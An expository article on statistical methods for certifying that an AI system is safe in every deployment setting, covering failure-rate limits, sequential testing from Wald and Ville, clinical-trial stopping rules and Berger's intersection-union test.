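# Certifying that a system is safe in every deployment setting when test results arrive over time

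## The claim that a system is safe in every setting

A safety certificate is a statement, backed by test results, that a system fails rarely enough to be put into use. Most systems are used in more than one setting. A hospital group may run the same diagnostic model on adults and newborns, and a software company may sell one language model to schools, banks and programmers. A model that does well with one group can do badly with another, so testers examine each group separately. Someone then has to combine the results into a single statement that the system is safe for every group, and say how likely that statement is to be wrong. The statistical tools for this came from work on gambling in the 1930s, factory inspection in the 1940s and, later, drug trials. Researchers began applying them to artificial intelligence in the 2020s.

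### Settings, failure rates and limits

A *setting* is one group of users, tasks or conditions in which the system runs and which testers can examine separately. The *failure rate* in a setting is the probability that one use of the system there ends in a defined unsafe outcome. The *limit*, written ε, is the highest failure rate that counts as safe. The *local claim* for a setting states that its failure rate lies below its limit, and the *composite claim* states that every local claim is true. If k settings have failure rates p₁, …, pₖ and share one limit, the composite claim amounts to

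max(p₁, …, pₖ) < ε,

so its truth depends entirely on the worst setting.

As a running example, suppose a developer plans to release an assistant in ten settings. The limit in each is one failure in 100 uses (ε = 1%), and the developer accepts at most a 5% chance of certifying the assistant when some setting is unsafe.

Testers cannot observe a failure rate directly, so they estimate it by running the system many times and counting failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) scores each language model response 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it is not, and estimates the probability of failure as the mean score over repeated responses to one prompt. The estimate depends on what counts as a failure. That study counted every label except "safe and coherent" as a failure, and the measured rates were especially sensitive to the border between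 that label and a failure to refuse. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a stricter judge, one that flags borderline answers, raises the measured failure rate of an unchanged model.

The result also depends on what counts as one use. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 as an example. It reports that four of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many of those were harmful. Users receive responses, but a reader can calculate only a rate per prompt from these figures, not a rate per response.

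The limit is a judgement about how much harm to tolerate, so testing cannot supply it. In some fields an authority has made that judgement. Aviation standards allow a safety-critical function such as flight control a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour (Levy and Perl, 2026, *Bounding the Black Box*). In animal welfare, exporters shipping sheep from Australia until recently had to keep deaths below 2%, and some slaughter schemes require the captive bolt to stun more than 95% of cattle immediately (Hampton, MacKenzie and Forsyth, 2019, *How many to sample?*). AI has no general limit of this kind. Levy and Perl found no numerical limit in the EU AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST or China's sectoral rules. They propose that a competent authority first set the acceptable failure probability in public, and that engineers then establish only whether a given system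 meets it. The running example assumes a limit of 1% to keep the arithmetic easy; a severe harm would call for a much lower one.

In practice the composite claim, or something like it, appears inside a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. This definition comes from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan) uses almost the same words. A safety case breaks a top-level claim into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each. Lee and colleagues give the examples "The aircraft control system is acceptably safe" and, for AI, "the model cannot perform X harmful capability". Neither contains a rate, a limit or a chance of error. Tests could support or refute a version stating that in each of the ten listed settings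 the assistant fails in fewer than one use in 100, and that the procedure behind the statement certifies an unsafe assistant at most 5% of the time.

### The average and the worst setting

Certifying the average across all settings can approve an assistant that is unsafe in one of them, although pooling the tests means fewer are needed. Suppose the assistant's failure rate is 0.2% in nine settings and 5% in the tenth. If all ten get equal use, the average is (9 × 0.2% + 5%) / 10 = 0.68%. The assistant passes, although users in the tenth setting meet a failure once in every 20 uses, five times the permitted rate. A bigger sample does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the average more precise. With 1,000 tests in each setting, testers should expect about 68 failures, 50 of them from the tenth setting. From that total they could correctly conclude with 95% confidence that the average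 is below roughly 0.83%, and so release an assistant that is unsafe in the tenth setting.

Uneven failure of this kind is common in language models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on many variants of school arithmetic problems and found that failures were strongly concentrated on a small subset of inputs. It also notes that if 99.9441% of responses are free of violations, as reported for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Thinking, there are still over 500 violations per million queries. If those violations cluster as the arithmetic errors do, a small group of users may encounter most of them.

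Averages are still the right target for some decisions. Total harm depends on the number of uses multiplied by the average failure rate. A million uses spread evenly over the ten settings would produce about 6,800 failures. If the tenth setting, which is the worst, gets very little use, a small improvement in the busiest setting may prevent more harm than fixing the tenth. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) targets the average. It models the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which engineers built a system, as a probability distribution, then draws test cases from it at random to show that the mean failure probability is below a required value.

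This works only if the mix of uses is known and does not change. In the example, the average stays under 1% as long as the tenth setting receives less than a sixth of all uses. If that setting receives a fifth, the average is 1.16%. Kaur shows that, in general, a record without failures on one mix of inputs places no upper bound on harm under another mix unless a further assumption links the two. To see how much the mixes can differ, Kaur compared the prompts of two well-known safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers type.

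Whether the composite claim is true does not depend on how users are distributed across the settings. The claim still involves averaging, because each failure rate is an average over the uses within one setting. Whoever draws up the list of settings therefore decides how much averaging the certificate contains. If the developer merged the tenth setting with six of the others in equal parts, the merged setting would have a failure rate of 0.89%, and the composite claim would become true without any change to the assistant.

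### Two ways to place the burden of proof

A statistical test supports a claim by rejecting its opposite. The tester starts by assuming that opposite, the *null hypothesis*, and rejects it if it would make results like those observed very improbable. *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors* compares this with a court, where the judge presumes innocence and convicts only on sufficient evidence. The *level* of a test, written α, is the highest probability it allows of rejecting a true null hypothesis. Its *power* is the probability that it rejects a false one. A court's presumption is fixed, but in safety testing someone has to choose the null hypothesis, and that choice determines which mistake α limits.

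One option is to presume the system unsafe. The *unsafe-somewhere null* is the hypothesis that at least one setting is at or above its limit. Statisticians call it a union null because it is true if any one of several statements is true. Rejecting it certifies the composite claim. Rejecting it when some setting is unsafe is a *false certification*, and the running example caps the probability of this error at α = 5%. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) set up the test of a single language model this way. Their null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at or above the tolerance, and failing to reject it when the model is safe keeps a useful model off the market. Hampton and colleagues use the same null for animal welfare and remark that it places the burden of proof on showing that harm is rare. *Affirmative safety* (2024) observes that in high-risk industries with mature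 risk management, this burden lies on the developer or manufacturer.

The other option is to presume that the system is safe. The *safe-everywhere null*, which statisticians call a global or intersection null, is the hypothesis that all settings are within their limits. Rejecting it shows that there is a failure somewhere, and a wrong rejection is a *false alarm*. *Enhancing system safety in critical architectures* gives the example of a cruise control that warns the driver when the distance to the next car is safe. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) tests a null of this kind, that no sizeable subgroup of inputs falls below a performance threshold. The safe-everywhere null suits an auditor who is looking for failures and wants to avoid false alarms.

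How tightly to control each error depends on how much harm it would do. Releasing a catastrophic system does more harm than delaying a harmless one, and Kaur turns this comparison into a rule. A regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as harmful as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, should permit release only when the odds of safety have reached 100 to 1. This is a reason to presume the system unsafe before release. A team monitoring a deployed system has more reason to limit false alarms, because it has thousands of chances a day to raise one.

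The second test cannot substitute for the first, because a lack of significant evidence that a system is unsafe does not show that it is safe. Suppose that testers run the assistant 20 times in the bad setting, where the true failure rate is 5% and the limit is 1%. They will see no failures 36% of the time. A single failure would not let them reject the presumption of safety either, because a setting exactly at the limit produces at least one failure in 20 runs 18% of the time, which is above the 5% significance level. They need at least two failures to reject it, so this setting passes the test 74% of the time, even though its failure rate is five times the limit. With fewer runs it passes more often, and with no runs it always passes.

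Critics of scientific practice have long objected to treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, examined projects that counted a replication as successful when neither the original study nor the repeat found a significant effect. Researchers can almost always achieve this kind of success by using small enough samples, and the criterion does not control the relevant error rates. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, tells biologists that conventional analysis of this type can argue only against a null hypothesis, never for it. *Statistical significance and its critics* attributes the problem to low power, meaning that a test may have had little chance of finding a real effect. AI evaluation has the same problem. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*,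 report that several widely cited findings that a model lacks a dangerous capability come from evaluations with too little power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

A test that raises no alarm is evidence of safety if the test was powerful. To show that it was, the tester must name a failure rate and show that the tests would have revealed a failure at that rate with 95% probability. But this is a test at the 5% level that presumes the system unsafe, so it does not justify the substitute.

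### The clean record for one setting

The simplest test of that kind certifies a setting after n tests without a failure. If the failure rate sits exactly at the limit, one use passes with probability 1 − ε, and n independent uses all pass with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. A setting above the limit has a smaller chance still, so (1 − ε)ⁿ is the highest probability of false certification under the rule. Setting it at or below α and taking logarithms (both are negative, which turns the inequality round) gives

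n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the tester needs 299 tests without a failure. Making the limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many tests. Kaur gives 2,995 tests for a limit of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. A higher limit and a lower confidence level require far fewer. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control policies learned by trial and error, needs about 45 episodes without a failure for a limit of 5% at 90% confidence.

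Solving the same formula for the failure rate gives an upper *confidence bound*. At 95% confidence, the method for calculating this bound from the data puts it at or above the true failure rate in at least 95% of repetitions. After n clean tests the bound is 1 − α^(1/n), and certifying when it falls below ε is equivalent to rejecting the null hypothesis. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends an approximation, the rule of three, to surgeons. After n operations without a given complication, its probability is at most 3/n with 95% confidence, provided n exceeds 30. For 520 clean prompts, the size of AdvBench, Kaur calculates an exact bound of 0.57%.

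When some tests do fail, the standard method is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact probability of each possible count. Hampton and colleagues chose it but noted that some statisticians find it too cautious. In one of their cases, 167 of 9,540 sheep died at sea, a rate of 1.75% against a standard of 2%. If the true rate had been 2%, the probability of a count that low would have been 0.042, which is small enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

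A clean-record rule often fails to certify safe systems. A setting with a true failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, gets through 299 tests without a failure only 55% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% does so 22% of the time. These percentages are the power of the test at those failure rates. A setting that isn't certified may therefore still be safe. The count of 299 applies to a single setting. Between 1982 and 2008, statisticians developed a rule for certifying all ten together.

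The derivation assumed that the tests were independent and that the judge made no mistakes. Real test prompts often come in families of paraphrases of one template, and a model that handles one paraphrase tends to handle the rest. Kaur describes a rough correction in which, for families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the number of tests is divided by 1.9. The 299 tests then count as about 157, and a setting at the limit passes around 20% of the time instead of the intended 5%. On this view, a red-teamer who sends a hundred probes, choosing each in light of the last, has run a single trial.

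A lenient judge causes a similar problem. If the judge misses half of all failures, a setting with a failure rate at the 1% limit appears to have a rate of 0.5%, and it also passes 22% of the time. Feng and colleagues propose measuring the judge's error rates on a small set of human-labeled responses, converting the limit into the rate at which such a judge would flag responses, and tightening the threshold to allow for uncertainty in those error rates.

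### Why results arrive over time

The figure of 299 also applies only if the tester fixes the number in advance, runs every test and looks at the outcome once. Few people test AI systems like that, partly because expert labels are slow and expensive. Zhou and colleagues describe practitioners who put together as few as 10 to 50 cases and decide along the way what to label next and when to stop. *CORE-RL* suggests adding episodes only while certification remains achievable given the early results, rather than committing to 10,000 at the outset. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that one difficulty with capability evaluations is that nobody can run them constantly.

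Testers also design later tests in response to earlier results. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff gave a long-running model limited internal use, saw failures that existing evaluations had missed, and paused access. They built new evaluations from those failures before restoring limited access.

People have to make decisions before the evidence is complete. In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, while it used smaller runs and evaluations to study model behaviour and check its safeguards. During such a hold, people will read the results as they come in, and each new result is a reason to consider lifting it. The guarantee behind the 299 tests does not cover this practice, because a tester who may restart the count after every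 failure will eventually get 299 clean tests in a row from the setting that fails once in 20 uses.

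## 1939 to 1983: testing while results are still arriving

A tester who restarts the count of 299 after every failure, and allows up to ten attempts, certifies a setting whose failure rate is exactly at the 1% limit about 40% of the time instead of 5%. Between 1939 and 1983, mathematicians and medical statisticians found ways to check results as they arrive while keeping the chance of a wrong rejection at 5%. Some of their methods let the tester look after every result and stop at any time, while others allow a limited number of looks planned in advance.

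### How repeated looks raise the error

The error also grows if the tester keeps every result, failures included, and repeats an ordinary 5% test as new results come in. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gave the figures for a comparison of two equally good treatments. Testing once finds a false difference 5% of the time. Testing five times at equal intervals raises this to 14%, ten times to 19%, and 100 times to 37%. Each added test raises the total by less than 5 percentage points because the tests share most of their data, so their errors overlap. If the testing never ends, the probability of finding a false difference is 100%.

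Checking repeatedly also raises the error rate in the running example. An ordinary 5% test of one setting can certify it after no failures in 299 tests, at most one in 473, at most two in 628 or at most three in 773. A tester who picks one of these rules beforehand has at most a 5% chance of certifying a setting whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. If the tester instead tries each rule in turn and stops at the first success, that chance rises to 7.6% by test 473 and 10.7% by test 773.

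Statisticians have long complained about this. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023) traces the complaint to William Feller, who found the practice in studies of extrasensory perception in 1940. Francis Anscombe later named it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Researchers kept doing it. In a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance. The lead author of a well-known study of "power posing" recalled running about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checking the effect along the way, which seemed to her at the time like a way to save money. Companies that compare two versions of a web page do much the same, according to *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), which says they watch results continuously while using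 methods meant for a fixed sample.

Nobody can enforce a ban on checking results as they arrive, because researchers rarely report in published articles how often they checked. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, conclude that statisticians should provide methods that allow for such checks.

### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald published such a method, the *sequential probability ratio test*, at the end of the Second World War. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared two specific hypotheses. In the running example, the null hypothesis puts the failure rate in a setting at the 1% limit, and the alternative puts it at 0.2%, the rate that the developer hopes for. The tester proceeds as follows:

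1. Start with a running measure of evidence equal to 1.
2. After each test, divide the probability of the result under the alternative by its probability under the null hypothesis, and multiply the evidence by this ratio.
3. If the evidence has reached 1/α, reject the null hypothesis and certify the setting.
4. If the evidence has fallen to β, stop without a certificate. Here β is the accepted chance of failing to certify a setting whose failure rate really is 0.2%.
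5. Otherwise run another test.

A clean result has probability 0.998 under the alternative and 0.99 under the null hypothesis, so it multiplies the evidence by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008. A failure has probability 0.002 under the alternative and 0.01 under the null hypothesis, so it multiplies the evidence by 0.2. After n clean results and f failures the evidence is

(0.998/0.99)ⁿ × 0.2ᶠ.

With α = 5%, the threshold is 20. If no test fails, the evidence reaches the threshold after 373 tests. One failure cuts the evidence to a fifth of its value, so the tester needs about 200 more passing tests, for a total of 573.

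If every test is clean, the fixed record needs fewer tests. After 299 clean tests the evidence in Wald's test is only about 11, and the tester has 74 more to run. But one failure invalidates the fixed record, and a setting with a true failure rate of 0.2% has a 45% chance of producing at least one in 299 tests. In Wald's test, a failure only delays certification. Testers certify such a setting at test 373 with probability 47%, by test 574 with probability 71% and by test 775 with probability 83%. If they keep testing, they eventually certify it, after 623 tests on average.

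The lower threshold lets the tester stop early on settings that are unlikely to be certified. With β = 5%, the tester gives up if the second failure comes by test 29 or the third by test 230. A tester who ignores the lower threshold still has at most a 5% chance of false certification. Textbooks often recommend a slightly lower upper threshold, (1 − β)/α, which is 19 here. It allows a certificate after 366 clean tests, but for a tester who never gives up, it only limits the chance of false certification to 1/19, or 5.3%.

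Wald's test usually needs fewer observations than a fixed-sample test with the same error rates. Ramdas and Wang illustrate this with a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. The best fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses to keep both error rates at 5%. In 10,000 simulated repetitions, Wald's test stopped after an average of 138 tosses when the coin was fair and 139 when it was biased. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis.

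That proof covers only the two hypotheses named in the test. When the simulated coin landed heads 55% of the time, halfway between those hypotheses, Wald's test took 235 tosses on average. Each test detected the bias only about half the time. A single run of Wald's test can also take much longer than average, so someone who has to plan for the worst case may prefer a fixed 280 tosses to an average of 139 with no maximum.

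### Ville's inequality

The threshold of 1/α comes from a theorem about gambling that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, six years before Wald's paper. Under *Ville's inequality*, a gambler who starts with one dollar, cannot go into debt and never gets a favourable bet has at most probability α of ever holding 1/α dollars.

To apply it, imagine a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is 1%. Before each test the gambler stakes everything. A clean result multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99, and a failure leaves a fifth of it. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

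0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.998 + 0.002 = 1,

so the bet is fair. At any higher failure rate the gambler loses on average. The gambler's money is the evidence in Wald's test, so one calculation covers every failure rate at or above the limit. At a failure rate of 0.2%, on the other hand, the money grows, doubling about every 144 tests in the long run.

The proof is short. Suppose that the null hypothesis is true. The gambler plans to stop on reaching 1/α dollars and, in any case, after N tests. Stopping early amounts to betting nothing on the remaining tests, so it cannot raise the average outcome, and the gambler's expected money at the end is at most one dollar. Let P be the probability that the gambler reaches 1/α. Since the money is never negative, the expected amount at the end is at least P × 1/α. Therefore

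P × 1/α ≤ 1, and so P ≤ α.

N can be as large as one likes, so the bound also holds for a gambler who never has to stop.

In the running example, the bound is almost exact. The evidence rises by less than 1% at a time, so it is at most 20.17 when it first passes 20. Testers who carry on indefinitely therefore certify a setting at the limit with a probability between 4.95% and 5%. This is nearly all the error the developer was willing to accept, and a lower threshold would break the guarantee.

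The betting argument also shows the problem with starting a new record after a failure. The rule of 299 clean tests is a bet on a failure rate of zero. Each clean result multiplies the money by 1/0.99, so one dollar grows to more than 20 after 299 tests, but the first failure loses everything. A tester who then starts a new record is like a bankrupt gambler who borrows another dollar and leaves the first out of the accounts. A gambler who bets on a failure rate of 0.2% still has some money after a failure and can keep betting with it.

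Ville's inequality makes Wald's test *anytime-valid*, meaning that its error guarantee holds whenever the tester looks or stops, for any reason, such as running out of budget or having a manager who wants an answer. *Confidence sequence*, a set of lecture notes, shows that limiting the chance of ever making an error is equivalent to limiting the chance of error at every possible stopping time, because one possible rule is to stop the first time the test is wrong.

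The guarantee requires the tester to fix the bet on each result before seeing it. It also requires that, if the setting is unsafe, the next test has at least a 1% chance of failing, given all the results so far. Independent draws from the actual uses in the setting meet the second requirement, but a series of paraphrases of one prompt may not.

### Robbins's confidence sequences

The gambler who bets on 0.2% must choose that rate before testing begins. If the true rate is above roughly 0.5%, the bet loses money over time even though the setting is within its limit. A setting with a rate of 0.7% is safe by the developer's standard, but testers would certify it only about a quarter of the time, no matter how long they tested.

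The remedy is to divide the starting dollar among several alternatives and add up the winnings. Ville had used such mixtures, and *Statistical Methods Related to the Law of the Iterated Logarithm* (Robbins, 1970) relies on them heavily. The total still cannot grow on average when the null hypothesis is true, because none of its parts can. If the gambler spreads the dollar evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1%, the money reaches $20 after 449 clean tests instead of 373. But with this mixture, the tester will eventually certify any setting whose failure rate is below 1%, with probability 1. Statisticians call this a test of power one. The wait can still be very long for a setting just under the limit.

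Herbert Robbins and Donald Darling used the same idea to estimate a quantity as well as to test it. An ordinary confidence interval keeps its 95% guarantee only at one sample size chosen beforehand. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and the probability that every one of them contains the true value is at least 95%. To construct it, the tester runs a separate betting game against each possible failure rate and discards a rate once the gambler betting against it reaches 20 dollars. The remaining rates form the current interval. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever discarding the true rate is at most 5%.

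Certification requires only the upper bounds. If the gambler spreads each stake evenly over all lower rates, the upper bound after n clean tests is 4.5/n, or 0.45% when n is about 1,000. The rule of three gives 0.3%, but it holds only if the tester set n in advance. The higher bound still holds if the tester checks the results and publishes an updated figure after every test.

Ramdas and colleagues write that this work occupied a small niche until around 2017, when statisticians began to develop the general theory of e-values and e-processes.

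### Planned looks in clinical trials

Doctors had the same problem with accumulating results, and an ethical reason to act on them, since a trial that continues too long gives some patients the worse treatment. Yet few used Wald's methods. Pocock explained that a tumour may take months to respond, reports from hospitals arrive late, and statisticians are too busy to recalculate after each patient. In a survey he reported of 40 cancer trials, the organisers of 33 had analysed results while the trial was running, often every four to six months. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none and only two used sequential methods.

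A *group-sequential design* fits these habits. The organisers plan a small number of looks at the data, each after another group of patients, and stop the trial if the result crosses the boundary set for that look. They choose the boundaries so that the total probability of crossing any of them by chance is 5%. Klim McPherson, a British statistician, made the idea accessible to doctors in a two-page note in 1974. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit the note's success to two simple tables, one showing how the error grows and the other giving the stricter significance level that corrects it.

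Pocock used the same strict significance level at every look. With five looks, each test has to be significant at 1.58%, and with ten at 1.06%. Dividing 5% by five would give 1%, which is stricter than necessary because successive looks share data, as *Sequential methods and trial protocols* explains.

One of Pocock's examples compared two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five analyses as results arrived. By the last analysis, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one treatment and 31 of 59 on the other. This difference was significant at the 5% level used for a single analysis, but not at the 1.58% level required for each of five, so Pocock described the advantage as interesting but inconclusive.

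Pocock also calculated the number of patients needed for 90% power when the treatments differ by half a standard deviation. A trial with one look at the data needs 168. A trial with five looks may need up to 203, but stops after 115 on average if the difference is real. Testing after every pair of patients raises the maximum to 242 and barely changes the average, at 117. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few looks, and he saw little point in planning more than five.

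He doubted that varying the level from look to look would be worth the complexity. A year later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed just that. Their boundary is extremely strict at the start, when there are few data, and relaxes until the final test is close to an ordinary one. For five looks and a total of 5%, the significance levels are:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|
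| 1 | 1.58% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.58% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.58% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 1.58% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.58% | 4.1% |

A trial with the constant boundary is more likely to stop early. With the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, an early fluctuation is unlikely to stop the trial, and a trial that runs to the end loses very little from its interim analyses. According to Gluud and Thorlund, most trial statisticians had come to favour conservative boundaries like this one by the late 1990s or early 2000s.

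Both designs assume a fixed number of looks at set points. Committees postpone meetings and hospitals recruit slowly, so in 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced a more flexible scheme. The organisers choose a *spending function*, α(t), where t is the fraction of the planned data already collected. The function starts at 0 and rises to the full 5% when t = 1. If one look takes place at t₁ and the next at t₂, the second may use up

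α(t₂) − α(t₁)

of the permitted error. The statistician sets the second boundary so that, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability of crossing it without having crossed the first equals that amount. With the simplest function, α(t) = 5% × t, a look at 40% of the data may use 2%, and a second look at 70% may use another 1.5%. That leaves 1.5% for the end. The organisers do not have to fix the number or dates of the looks, but they have to fix the function and the planned total, and they must not schedule a look because the latest results seem promising. American and European drug regulators endorsed spending plans of this kind in guidance published in 1998.

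### When planned looks are better

A similar plan for one setting of the running example could have two looks, after 405 and 810 tests. The tester certifies at the first look if there have been no failures, and at the second if there have been at most three in total. For a setting at the limit, the chance of wrongly certifying is 1.7% at the first look and a further 3.2% at the second, or 4.9% in total.

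If the true failure rate is 0.2%, this plan leads to a certificate 92% of the time and takes 630 tests on average. Wald's test, with the same maximum of 810 tests, leads to one 83% of the time and takes about 543. The plan certifies more often because it divides the allowed chance of error between only two planned looks, while Wald's test spreads it over all 810 points where the tester could stop.

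The advantage disappears if the tester departs from the plan. Suppose there are four failures in the first 810 tests and the developer asks for another 405. The plan has no boundary for a third look. If the tester uses the ordinary 5% rule, which allows six failures in 1,215 tests, the total probability of certifying a setting at the limit rises from 4.9% to 7.0%. Further extensions raise it again. Wald's test remains valid if the tester continues, and if there are no more failures the evidence reaches 20 after 1,173 clean results. Pocock wrote that organisers can never apply statistical stopping rules rigorously, though he thought the rules would make decisions more objective.

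Recent comparisons differ on how large a sample anytime-valid tests need relative to fixed-sample tests, partly because they measure different things. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) reports that existing anytime-valid methods often need nearly twice the sample to match the power of a fixed test. In one of its experiments, with a tight maximum of 510 observations, an anytime-valid test based on likelihood ratios had a power of 0.44, against 0.90 for the fixed test. The paper's own method, which predicts what the fixed test would decide, reached 0.91. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) instead gave each test the maximum it needed for a given power. The anytime-valid tests needed higher maximums, but they often stopped early, so their average sample was no larger than the fixed one and sometimes smaller. The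 first result is more relevant to someone with a hard limit on the number of tests, and the second to someone who pays for each test and can extend the budget.

*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) compares anytime-valid monitoring with group-sequential designs and recommends the latter when the schedule of looks is stable and power matters most. The anytime-valid measure stays valid if the schedule changes or the trial runs past its planned end, so the paper recommends keeping it as a running record alongside the planned analysis. The tester still needs to set a rule in advance for which of the two decides. If the tester may certify when either one allows it, and each has a 5% chance of error, the total chance of error can be close to 10%.

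Drug trials also use *adaptive designs*, which let the organisers change the sample size or the number of stages in response to the data without fixing a rule for those changes in advance. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that the main tools for such trials are formally equivalent to anytime-valid tests. Planned trials can therefore also allow departures from the plan, provided that the statistician builds this freedom into the test before seeing the data.

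## 1982 to 2008: the rule for certifying every setting at once

The methods described so far certify one setting. The American statistician Roger Berger showed in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980) that a developer can certify ten settings at once if the system passes a test at the ordinary 5% level in each. The report appeared as a journal article two years later. Statisticians usually make each test stricter when they run several, because each test is another chance to make a mistake, but the claim that every setting is safe doesn't require this correction. Claims about only some of the settings do, and the size of the correction depends on the claim.

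### Berger's rule

Berger's example was upholstery fabric, which a buyer wants to be strong, keep its colour and resist fire. The industry standard set nine requirements, including a breaking strength of at least 50 pounds and a surface that withstands 15,000 cycles of rubbing. Berger proposed testing each requirement separately at level α and accepting the fabric only if it passes every test. He suspected such a simple rule could not be new, but he had not found it in the literature.

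Statisticians call this rule the *intersection-union test*. The null hypothesis is a union, that the system is unsafe in at least one of the ten settings, and the tester rejects it only at an intersection, when the system passes in all ten. In the running example, the tester certifies the assistant if it completes 299 tests in each setting without a failure.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that the composite claim is false. Then at least one setting is at or above its limit; call it setting 7. All ten settings can pass only if setting 7 passes, so

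P(all ten pass) ≤ P(setting 7 passes) ≤ α.

The tester does not know which setting is unsafe, but the same inequality holds whichever one it is. Adding settings only adds conditions that the system must meet to be certified, so it cannot raise the chance of false certification.

The proof does not multiply probabilities across settings, so the results in different settings can depend on one another in any way, such as when two settings share test prompts. This mattered for the fabric, where some measurements were counts, others were continuous and several were probably correlated. Berger thought a realistic joint model of all nine measurements would be very difficult to build, while a test for each one was easy.

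Each setting's own test must still have level α. A series of paraphrases can break that guarantee in one setting, and a lenient judge who scores all the responses can break it in all ten. As long as the guarantee holds, the tester can choose any test for each setting, including a clean record, a Clopper–Pearson bound or a plan with two looks. Later statisticians used the same argument with evidence that stays valid no matter when someone checks it.

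Berger proved that, under mild conditions, the rule's chance of false certification can come arbitrarily close to α. This happens when one setting sits at the limit and the others almost never fail, so the tester cannot relax the ten individual tests. In other cases, the chance can be much lower. If all ten settings sit exactly at the limit, the chance that they all pass independent tests is about 0.05¹⁰, or one in ten trillion, far below the permitted 5%. Berger also used a theorem that Erich Lehmann had published in 1952 to show that, under stricter conditions, the rule has the highest power among all non-random rules in which a better test result can never turn certification into refusal.

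### Why an alarm needs a correction

In 1953 the statistician S. N. Roy described the *union-intersection test*, which addresses the opposite problem. An auditor starts from the null hypothesis that the system is safe in every setting, and raises an alarm if any one setting gives significant evidence of danger. Each added setting is therefore another chance for a false alarm.

Suppose the auditor runs 299 tests in each of ten settings, and every setting's failure rate is exactly at the limit. Each setting has a 3.2% chance of producing seven or more failures, so seven failures in one setting are significant at the 5% level. If the settings are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten produces seven or more is 28%. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, the auditor has to wait for nine failures in a single setting, which lowers the overall chance to 3.5%.

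The two names are easy to mix up. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger corrected commenters on a statistics blog who had credited him with the union-intersection method. He pointed out that the union-intersection method, like most ways of combining tests, requires individual tests with levels below α for the overall test to have level α.

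### Naming the safe settings

Suppose that nine of ten settings pass, and the developer wants to drop the tenth and certify the rest. The new claim is that these nine named settings are safe, and the developer chose them after seeing the results. Berger's proof does not cover this claim, because the certificate no longer depends on every setting passing. If all ten settings are at the limit and each is tested at the 5% level, at least one passes about 40% of the time, and the developer then wrongly names it as safe.

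The error to control here is the *familywise error rate*, the probability of naming at least one unsafe setting as safe. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of settings. Each of the ten settings then gets a level of 0.5% and needs 528 clean tests instead of 299. This keeps the familywise error rate to at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%, no matter how the settings depend on one another.

In 1979 Sture Holm found a way to recover some of the lost power. His procedure uses each setting's *p-value*, the lowest level at which the setting would pass. For n clean tests and a limit of 1%, the p-value is 0.99ⁿ. Bartroff and Song (2013) describe the procedure in *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling Type I and II Familywise Error*. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with α/10, the second with α/9 and so on up to α/1, and stops at the first that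 exceeds its threshold. The tester may name the settings before that point. The setting with the best record still needs 528 clean tests, but the second needs 517 and the last only 299. Like Bonferroni's correction, the procedure works under any dependence between settings.

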